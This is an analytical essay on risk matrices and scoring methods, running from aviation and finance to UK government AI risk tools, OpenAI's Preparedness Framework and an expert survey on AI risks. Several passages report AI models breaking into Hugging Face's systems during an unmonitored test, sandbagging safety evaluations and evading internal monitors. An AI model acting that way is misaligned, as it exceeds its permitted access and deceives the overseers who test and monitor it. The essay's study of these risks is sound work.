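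Professionals might do better than the public. Participants who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the ordinary design, but they made up only 359 of the 1,260 people in the second experiment. Expertise also doesn't always help people read logarithmic scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

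The experiments also tested whether people care more about likelihood or impact. Participants could move a flood risk down one level on either axis, at the same cost. In the first experiment, the average preference was 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always reduce likelihood) to 1 (always reduce impact), so people chose to reduce impact about 55% of the time. The matrix's design made no difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that matrices lead readers to overlook severe events, at least when someone else has already put those events in the right cell.

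Colour seems to distort choices too. The Winton Centre reports in a leaflet that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet gives no figures for the size of the effect.

This could waste money under the hospital's scoring rules. Reducing the likelihood of an impact-4 risk from 3 to 2 lowers its score from 12 to 8, which moves it out of the "high" category. Reducing the likelihood of an impact-5 risk from 5 to 4 lowers its score from 25 to 20, which leaves it in the top category. If each likelihood and impact band is ten times the one below, the second change removes 1,000 times as much expected loss, but only the first changes the colour. The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

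Participants in all these experiments received finished ratings. The results therefore show a lot about how people read a grid, but they don't measure whether the people who fill one in get the likelihood right.

### The rating of the 737 MAX's flight software

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

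The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS counteracted this by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor measured too steep an angle, and one faulty sensor was enough to set it off.

Before an airliner can enter service in the United States, its maker has to consider what happens if each system fails. Engineers classify each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines the safety requirements for the equipment and for the crew's procedures and training. Unlike the hospital's grid, this method has engineers choose the severity, and the rules then set how rare the failure has to be. But it still pairs severity with probability, and the rating still determines how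 much attention a problem gets.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of its MCAS software in normal flight "major", even if the software moved the tail as far as it could. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a "major" failure should be a remote possibility and might reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload. Boeing reasoned that pilots would readily notice the tail moving, could return to level flight with the normal controls and, if the movement continued, would recognise a known fault and follow the procedure for it.

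Boeing had tested this in a flight simulator, but only by moving the tail as MCAS would. It had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would have set off other warnings at the same time. On the real flights, the crews had to work out what was wrong while the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

The outcome depended heavily on the crew. Different pilots had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They eventually switched off the electric control of the tail, flew on by hand and landed. On the next flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric control, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches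 appear to have been on again shortly before the crash, and the software acted once more.

So the wrong input was severity. More precisely, the severity rating contained a hidden probability. If q is the chance that a crew fails to regain control in time, then the expected loss from each failure is

q × (loss of the aircraft) + (1 − q) × (a difficult flight).

A rating of "major" treats q, the chance that a software failure kills everyone on board, as zero. With 150 people on board, a q of only 1% would mean 1.5 expected deaths per failure. Boeing had no good estimate of q for a faulty sensor, because its tests had left out the extra warnings the fault would set off, but it recorded a rating as if q were known.

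Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, already allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, and Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models. The NTSB later described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what the crews had faced. Its recommendations concerned the certification process, and it left analysis of the pilots' actions to the investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

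Boeing first developed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. After test pilots assessed the revised system in a simulator in 2016, Boeing kept the same classification. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by 28 experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, described the redesign as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. The reviewers questioned whether poor communication was partly responsible for the failure to deal with the consequences of the redesign.

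JATR also criticised the rule under which the FAA had approved the MAX as a modified 737. The rule worked for separate changes, but the reviewers found that it did not adequately cover how changes add up or how pilots would cope with them. They recommended that the FAA update its guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures. More broadly, they wanted designs to remove hazards so that safety would depend less on the pilot.

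A different grid would not have prevented the mistake. If Boeing had calculated the expected loss but still assumed that every crew would respond in time, the result would also have been reassuring. But a "catastrophic" rating would have led to stricter requirements under the same rules.

### Value at risk and the finance record

Banks and other companies often call a coloured risk matrix a heat map. Institutions use matrices for financial risk as well as safety, but the best-known measure of trading risk is value at risk, a different tool whose failures should not count as failures of matrices.

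Value at risk is the smallest loss that a portfolio has at most a chosen chance, such as 1%, of exceeding over a chosen period. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100.

Value at risk doesn't show how bad the worst day in 100 could be. Suppose two trading desks each lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, one loses $12 million and the other loses $2 billion. Both have a 99% one-day value at risk of $10 million, but that remaining day adds $120,000 to the first desk's expected daily loss and $20 million to the second's.

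Value at risk can also miss a rare loss entirely. Suppose a bank makes a loan of $100 million that has a 0.9% chance of becoming worthless within a year. Its one-year value at risk at the 99% level is zero, because the probability of any loss is below 1%. If the bank makes a second, independent loan on the same terms, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.8%, and the value at risk jumps to $100 million, although the expected loss only doubles, from $900,000 to $1.8 million.

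The weakness resembles that of a matrix's open-ended top band, but the causes differ. Value at risk needs a probability for every size of loss, which analysts often estimate from past prices, so a long calm period can make a portfolio look safe. A matrix needs only a judgement of which band an event belongs in. Analysts can also report the average loss on the days beyond the cut-off, which would be $12 million for the first desk and $2 billion for the second. That figure still depends on a reliable estimate of the tail, and it would not help a team that had put an event in the wrong cell of a matrix.

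A bank's losses would be evidence against heat maps if documents showed the grid, the rating entered and the decision based on it, as the reviews of the 737 MAX did. Showing only that the bank used heat maps would not be enough, because most large organisations use them for something.

### Did the grid mislead, or record an earlier mistake?

One way to tell whether a bad rating came from the inputs or the grid is to correct the inputs and rate the risks again. In the drilling example, the usual scoring put the blowout last even though nobody had misjudged its probability or loss, so the grid was at fault. With MCAS, correcting the severity would have changed the rating, so the rules would have worked with better information.

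The distinction is less clear than this test suggests, because a rating can hide the mistake that produced it. The "major" rating came from an argument about what pilots would notice and do, and the word alone did not show that the argument depended on tests without the extra warnings. The safety assessment that the NTSB examined did not mention those warnings either. Boeing's engineers reviewed the hazard again in 2016, so the rating did not stop them from checking, but they relied on the same assumption.

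Scales can also encourage errors that people already tend to make. An engineer with no idea how likely an event is may pick the middle band because the form requires a number. Adding "unknown" as an option might lead to more honest answers. The 737 MAX case suggests a similar change to the severity scale. The engineers could have written down the assumption that kept the rating at "major" and the test that would show whether it was true.

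## How do governments and AI companies score AI risks?

The British government uses one method to score the risks of its departments' own AI projects and another for national emergencies. OpenAI uses a set of criteria to decide which of its models' abilities to track. A model that behaves well in safety tests but badly after release is a good test case for all three methods, because nobody knows how likely this is and it would disrupt many plans.

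### The toolkit for government AI projects

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is guidance for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI systems. Teams score each risk as the hospital did, by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands are probability ranges, and the impact bands cover several kinds of harm, including financial loss.

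| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–50,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–1 million |
| 5 | over 80% | over £1 million |

A 4.9% chance of a catastrophe scores 5 (likelihood 1 × impact 5). A 0.001% chance of the same catastrophe also scores 5, although it is 4,900 times less likely. A 60% chance of a minor impact scores 8 (likelihood 4 × impact 2), so it ranks above both. The top impact band has no upper limit, so catastrophes of very different severity can also get the same score.

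| Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £30,000 | 8 | £18,000 |
| 4.9% | £1 billion | 5 | £49 million |
| 0.001% | £1.1 million | 5 | £11 |

The first risk outranks the second, although its expected loss is about 2,700 times smaller. The second also ties with a negligible risk. If the team raises its estimate for the second risk from 4.9% to 5%, the score doubles to 10 and the risk moves to the top, but nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of AI failure that precisely.

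A risk in the lowest likelihood band, "rare", can score at most 5, while a 25% chance of losing £12,000 scores 6. If a team rates the risk of a model fooling its testers as "rare", that risk will rank below the possible £12,000 loss, however much harm the model could do.

The government accepts that AI projects have little history to learn from and suggests four ways to estimate likelihood: past data, measurements of the model's accuracy and bias, expert judgement, and trials with users. These work well for a chatbot that gives wrong answers but badly for a model that fools its testers, because there are few past cases and such a model would do well in both the measurements and the trials. The estimate then depends on expert judgement, and experts may disagree.

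The likelihood scale also doesn't specify a time period. A failure with a 2% chance each year scores 1 if the team considers only the next year, but 2 if the team considers the next five years, because its chance over that period is about 10%.

When a risk has several possible outcomes, a team may score its impact using the worst one or an average weighted by probability. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of giving many people wrong advice about benefits, which scores 2 for likelihood. Nine times in ten the mistake costs £20,000 to put right, an impact of 2, and one time in ten it costs £5 million, an impact of 5. Using the worst outcome gives a risk score of 10. Weighting the impact scores gives an average impact of 2.3 and a risk score of 4.6. The expected loss is £51,800 either way, and £50,000 of that comes from the £5 million outcome, so the weighted score understates the outcome that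 matters most.

### What the toolkit is for

Some of this criticism is unfair, because the toolkit is meant only for departments' own AI projects. A loss of £1 million may well be a catastrophe for one of those. An outage of more than 24 hours also scores a 5. A team running a benefits chatbot doesn't need a separate band for the collapse of civilisation.

The government also tells teams to list as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem". The scenario in which a model fools its testers should therefore at least get onto the list, but problems arise when the team scores it.

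After scoring, teams compare each risk with the department's risk appetite, meaning how much risk of each kind it will accept. A strict appetite can lead a department to act on a possible disaster despite its low score, because the department may refuse that kind of risk altogether. The sample definitions of appetite are uneven. At the strictest level for legal risk, a department rejects any project that might face a legal challenge, even one that is highly unlikely to succeed. At the strictest level for harm to people and the environment, it rejects projects with a "high chance" of harm. A department that took these definitions literally could turn down a project over a hopeless lawsuit and accept one with a small chance of killing somebody. The government tells departments to adapt the samples, so a careful department could fix this.

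The UK government also encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams. This could help with faults common to many departments. If 30 departments use the same supplier's model, a hidden fault could hit all of them at once, but each department would score it only 5 on its own list. Somebody reading all 30 lists might notice that they describe one event. Whether anyone does will depend on how many departments send in their logs.

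### The National Risk Register

The UK government has a separate grid for national emergencies. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

The register also scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, but its likelihood bands are much finer at the bottom.

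| Score | Toolkit | National Risk Register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 5–20% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 20–50% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 50–80% | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 80% | over 25% |

The register gives a 4.9% chance a 3 and a 0.001% chance a 1, while the toolkit gives both the same score. The register also sets the period over which officials estimate likelihood. They use the next five years for accidents and natural disasters, and the next two for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change faster.

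Rare disasters can rank high on this grid. The government's list of the most significant risks includes a national power outage, which the government describes as unlikely but catastrophic. The list also includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by a germ that nobody has identified yet, which scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

Nobody knows what germ will cause Disease X, but its probability is not very uncertain, so it is not a good counterexample to the claim that these rankings neglect uncertain developments. Flu pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 and Covid-19 in 2020 make five pandemics in 108 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is about 21%, which is within the register's band of 5–25%. This is only a rough check, because most of the five were milder than the register's scenario. There is no such record for an advanced AI system that escapes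 human control.

### Why AI is not on the grid

The register's grid covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The government treats AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method in a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis.

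The 2025 register treated AI this way, and in February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the reply from Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister. He said that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not say whether the next edition would include them.

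AI is still a chronic risk in the July 2026 edition. The government added a "digital resilience failure" and disruption to data infrastructure as acute risks, and says it continues to monitor how AI affects the other entries. For example, AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The officials responsible for each risk must also show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it and make it worse. This addresses one weakness of a matrix, which scores each event separately even though better AI might raise the odds of several at once.

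Calling AI a chronic risk is reasonable because much of its effect on a country will probably be gradual, such as growing dependence on a few suppliers. Calling it chronic also means officials don't have to invent a probability for something that has never happened. But loss of control could be sudden. A system that copied itself onto outside computers and began attacking hospitals would fit the government's definition of an acute risk, which is a discrete event that needs an emergency response.

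The label matters because the two lists have different uses. Jarvis described the scenarios in the National Risk Register as a basis for emergency preparedness. Companies and local authorities that plan from the public register will find advice there on pandemics and floods, but a loss-of-control scenario in a department's own list is less useful to them. In this case the uncertain development went to a different list rather than getting a low score, and outsiders can't easily tell how much attention that list gets.

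### The worst case that planners choose

The government scores each risk on the grid using a scenario it calls the reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. In the disease X scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks. The aim is to keep preparations proportionate, since no country could afford to prepare for the worst imaginable version of every risk.

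The drawback is that the extremes may account for most of the expected loss, as with the AI agent that has a 1% chance of destroying data worth $1 billion. A planner assessing AI risks also has to decide which outcomes are highly unlikely without knowing their odds.

Covid-19 showed how much a risk's score depends on the scenario chosen. Pandemic flu had been near the top of the British risk register for years. The 2017 edition had a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, whose worst case was several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

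The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It found that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic flu, and had planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for stopping its spread. It also criticised them for paying too little attention to how one risk sets off others, and for linking their plans too weakly to the risk assessment.

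A high rank was not enough, because officials had already made a mistake in choosing what the entry would describe. The government now says that it accepts challenges from outside experts and prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. That should help if the next emergency is unexpected. Officials could make the same mistake with AI. If they wrote a loss-of-control entry about a model that copies itself to other computers, planners might prepare for that and miss a model that quietly puts flaws into the software it writes.

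### Which abilities does OpenAI track?

AI companies could use risk matrices too. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other safety-critical industries that companies trying to build human-level AI could adopt. Two of them, risk matrices and checklists, are for evaluating risks.

OpenAI's method is closer to a checklist. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

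- Plausible: somebody can describe a chain of causes that leads from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible way for the harm to reach the severe level.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

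Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that crosses the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what the Critical safeguards should be.

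OpenAI has Research Categories for abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still lead to severe harm, and it works on understanding and measuring the threat. The five categories are acting alone over long periods, surviving and spreading without human help, undermining safeguards, helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons, and sandbagging. A model that is sandbagging fools its testers by behaving differently in a safety test than in real use.

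OpenAI's five tests are a form of certainty-by-importance screening. "Severe", "net new" and "irremediable" concern importance, while "plausible" and "measurable" concern how well OpenAI understands the threat. None of the tests uses a probability, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess one, and a risk cannot drop out because someone scored an unknown likelihood as 1.

### What the tests screen out

The plausibility test probably excludes little. An ability passes if someone can give a sensible account of how it leads to disaster, and people have given such accounts for all five Research Categories. The test does exclude dangers that nobody has thought of, as any list would.

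The requirement that a risk be measurable excludes more. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, which could cause severe harm. OpenAI moved them from its tracked list to its research list in 2025 because, it said, the subject cannot be fully studied without access to classified information. It said the threat models for AI's abilities to act alone and to spread were not mature enough. Sandbagging is even harder to measure, because a model with this ability can deliberately underperform on the tests.

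A harm that builds up slowly, and that people could still undo at each stage, fails OpenAI's fifth test, which covers speed and reversibility. The National Risk Register, by contrast, puts AI on the list of chronic risks. A gradual loss of human control would therefore fit the government's chronic list but fall outside OpenAI's tracked one, unless it became irreversible.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had tracked. It said the risk did not meet its criteria, which cover only harms it defines as severe, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. That looks like a judgement about how important the risk is and who should act on it, so it is weaker evidence that the tests count a lack of knowledge against a risk.

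One development that is both uncertain and pivotal does pass the tests. OpenAI tracks AI that speeds up AI research, even though it says the consequences could be hard to predict. The company made this measurable by choosing a rate of progress. One sign of the Critical level is a model that produces a whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. People can notice this happening without knowing how likely it was, though by then there may not be much time to respond.

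The research list has no threshold that would halt development by itself, but finding an ability on it still has some consequences. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it says it will either find a way around it or assume the model's capability matches a cautious upper estimate. If a model can undermine safeguards and is also dangerous in a tracked area, OpenAI has to show that its protections would still work.

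### The critics' view

Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, object to this kind of rule. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written in a personal capacity, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the published frameworks of five companies, including the 2023 version of OpenAI's.

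One assessment judges AI companies' risk frameworks on how they handle threats that people understand, improve understanding, and allow for threats nobody understands yet. It found that most companies attempt the first, some do a little of the second, and hardly any do the third. According to the assessment, mature industries assume they have missed something important and prepare for it.

Collman and colleagues take their best example from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In 2025 its policy mentioned the risks of highly persuasive AI but made no commitments about them, because Anthropic did not think it understood the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify leaving a risk out by showing that the chance of catastrophe is below some stated percentage, but not by saying that nobody understands the risk. This seems right, because a list that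 leaves out poorly understood risks will tend to contain the dangers that people already know how to handle.

They also want companies to estimate the total risk of their activities, including risks nobody has identified, and to stop if that total exceeds the benefits. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, and accept that an AI company's first estimates would be guesses.

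This part of the argument is less convincing because NASA has test data on rocket parts, while two honest experts might put the chance that a model is hiding its abilities at 0.1% and 10%. Collman and colleagues also argue that companies are under strong pressure to play down their risks, and a company under that pressure would choose 0.1%. Collman and colleagues would say, fairly, that a published number at least gives outsiders something to challenge, but that only helps if outsiders have enough information to show that the number is wrong.

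OpenAI's 2025 version addresses some of the complaints. It includes the research list and treats a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, but it still doesn't estimate the total risk.

### A threshold in use

The best argument for requiring measurement is that a threshold set in advance can force a company to act while it is still unsure. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. From that day it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it later paused many Astra projects until they met stricter security rules.

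By September 1, OpenAI had firmer evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI rated the model Critical, delayed parts of its development and release, and then decided the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI treated "we can't rule it out" as a reason for caution. Under the government's toolkit, a team in the same position would have had to choose a number, and any estimate under 5% would have scored 5 at most. OpenAI's approach is better for an uncertain danger, as long as the danger has a threshold.

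Another incident that summer suggests what happens otherwise. During a test of its hacking skills, an unreleased OpenAI model that was not being monitored broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do and that, for AI, "you should expect the unexpected."

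According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include every training run and test in which a model could use tools. This was a ranking, and OpenAI had put the dangerous work too low on it. The five tests did not directly cause the mistake, since cybersecurity was already on the tracked list. But the model's decision to attack a real company is closer to the abilities on the research list, such as acting alone, than to hacking skill.

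Ranking is hard to avoid, because monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company now requires the system for all trial-and-error training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. This rule, based on ability, replaces a judgement about which runs look risky, so no one has to predict what a particular model will try.

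### Laws that fill in the list

Laws can make a company cover some of the risks its own tests leave out. OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet rules in California and the European Union. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, and sets the threshold for a serious risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

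The new entries are underdeveloped, however, which can happen when a law requires a company to list a risk before anyone has a good way to measure it. OpenAI describes three levels for loss of control, and at the highest nobody can reliably detect whether a model is evading human control. But except for the risks of AI improving itself, it calls these levels "exploratory" and says they may change a lot. It says the same about manipulation, which it would rather handle by watching for misuse after release than by testing beforehand.

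Measurement can improve, though. In 2025, sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, was on OpenAI's research list because the company could not yet track it properly. By September 2026, OpenAI could demonstrate it in a model that it was about to release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the finished model, describes how Astra did badly on tests without getting caught when told to do so. Astra could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this under instruction and that it broke safety rules less often than the previous model.

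Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI says it needs a broader approach and stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. The new version could give sandbagging and the other abilities on the research list their own thresholds, with a rule that a model counts as having crossed one unless OpenAI can show otherwise.

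## What happened when 272 experts ranked AI risks by severity and likelihood?

A panel of 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and ranked AI systems with dangerous capabilities first. Those capabilities include deception, so a model that fools its testers falls partly under the top-ranked risk. The panel is a good test of the criticism of likelihood-and-impact rankings because the researchers collected a range of probabilities from each expert and published the data.

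### How the panel worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The survey ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all three.

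The 24 risks come from an MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists. They range from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030.

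| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale, which covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, the environment and democracy. A global collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic, for example. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level among them.

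The experts could divide points among several impact levels for each risk, whereas the hospital's managers had to choose one. For the AI agent that would probably do no damage but might do $1 million or even $1 billion worth, an expert could put 90 points on negligible, 9 on substantial and 1 on severe.

The experts assessed each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they are ("business as usual"), and then assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks ("pragmatic mitigations").

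### The top five

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, the average level of harm. These were the top five under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
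| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems produce by accident, since deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities at 12%, and was at least 5% for all 24.

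### What the mean severity hides

The researchers calculate mean severity by multiplying each level's number, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, by its share of the points and adding the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% of the points on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. The products are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, so the mean is 2.55.

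Very different risks can have the same average rating. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm and another has an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3. But the first would cause at most $100 million in losses and 99 casualties, while the second has an expected toll of at least $50 billion and more than 500,000 deaths.

The levels form an ordinal scale, and the money bands grow about a hundredfold at each step, so averaging the levels is roughly like averaging the logarithms of the losses. The result describes a typical loss rather than the expected loss, which depends mostly on the largest losses.

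MIT's public *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* makes this problem worse for the invented pair. It plots mean severity against the chance of substantial or worse harm. That chance is 100% for the certain harm and 50% for the gamble, so the chart would show the two as equally severe and the certain harm as likelier. A reader working down from the top right corner would reach the certain harm first, even though it is the smaller risk.

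Among the real risks, dangerous capabilities and false information show the same effect less strongly. Their mean severities differ by 0.05, or about 1.5%, but their chances of catastrophe differ by a factor of 1.7. The means are close because false information is more severe when there is no catastrophe. Without the catastrophic points, average severity is about 3.08 for dangerous capabilities, from (3.49 − 0.215 × 5) ÷ 0.785, and about 3.21 for false information.

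The experts expected false information to do a fair amount of harm in most futures and dangerous capabilities to do enormous harm in some. The enormous harms matter more for expected loss. In monetary terms, catastrophic outcomes account for most of the expected loss from either risk, even if each catastrophe costs only the $100 billion minimum.

The choice of measure also affects which risks make the top five. The experts gave AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but it is not in the top five by mean severity. False information is in that top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. It would drop out if the risks were ranked by that chance, because at least five others have higher figures. Readers who find the study through a headline such as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential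 for catastrophe* (2026) could easily mistake the published five for the five risks most likely to cause catastrophe.

Anyone can check this because the researchers published both measures. By default, MIT's interactive chart *Severity Rankings* sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe, but readers can switch to the mean or the whole distribution.

The chance of catastrophe also has a weakness as a measure, because the top level of the scale is open-ended, as on most matrices. A disaster that kills everybody counts as level 5, the same as one that kills a million people, although it kills about 8,000 times as many. If the scale had a sixth level for extinction, misalignment might look even worse compared with false information.

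### Averaging the experts

The study averages over levels of harm and then over experts. Averaging experts' probabilities is less of a problem than averaging levels, because a mean probability is a reasonable input to an expected-loss calculation if every expert deserves equal weight. But the mean doesn't show whether the experts agreed.

If five experts each put 80 points on substantial harm and 20 on catastrophic harm, the average is 80 and 20. The average is the same if four experts are certain of substantial harm and the fifth is certain of catastrophe. In the first case, all five are unsure, and more research on the risk might help. In the second, the obvious thing to do is ask the fifth expert why.

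Saeri and colleagues noticed that the panel put many points on both the middle levels and the top one. They suggest that the experts were unsure how large the harm would be rather than whether it would happen. That may be right, but the averages can't establish it, because disagreement between confident experts could produce the same averages. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) studied another panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the variation in forecasts about AI.

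A few high answers can also pull up a mean. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. This risk would therefore appear about three times as likely in a ranking that used means instead of medians.

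Experts on the Delphi panel disagreed most about the extremes of severity. Most experts' average severity was close to "substantial", but they differed sharply on how many points to give catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues write that experts disagreed more about AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation because these risks have no historical record.

In their written comments on misalignment, the experts disagreed widely, including about how AI works. One wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another expected that by 2030 models would do a week or two of a software engineer's work unaided, and thought it quite likely that a misaligned model would use this ability to cause a catastrophe.

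The experts still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's comments. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds, but this may not settle the disagreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and AI experts looked for events before 2030 that would shift their views most. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

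### Risks that did not fit the scale

The study's charts show 23 risks and leave out one, AI welfare, which is the possibility that AI systems could have interests of their own and that people might harm them. The experts did rate this risk, but none of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems. The researchers told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult.

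The experts' comments suggest that they were answering different questions. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that otherwise people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming. Another mostly worried that people would make bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems could suffer. A single severity score that combined these two answers would mean very little.

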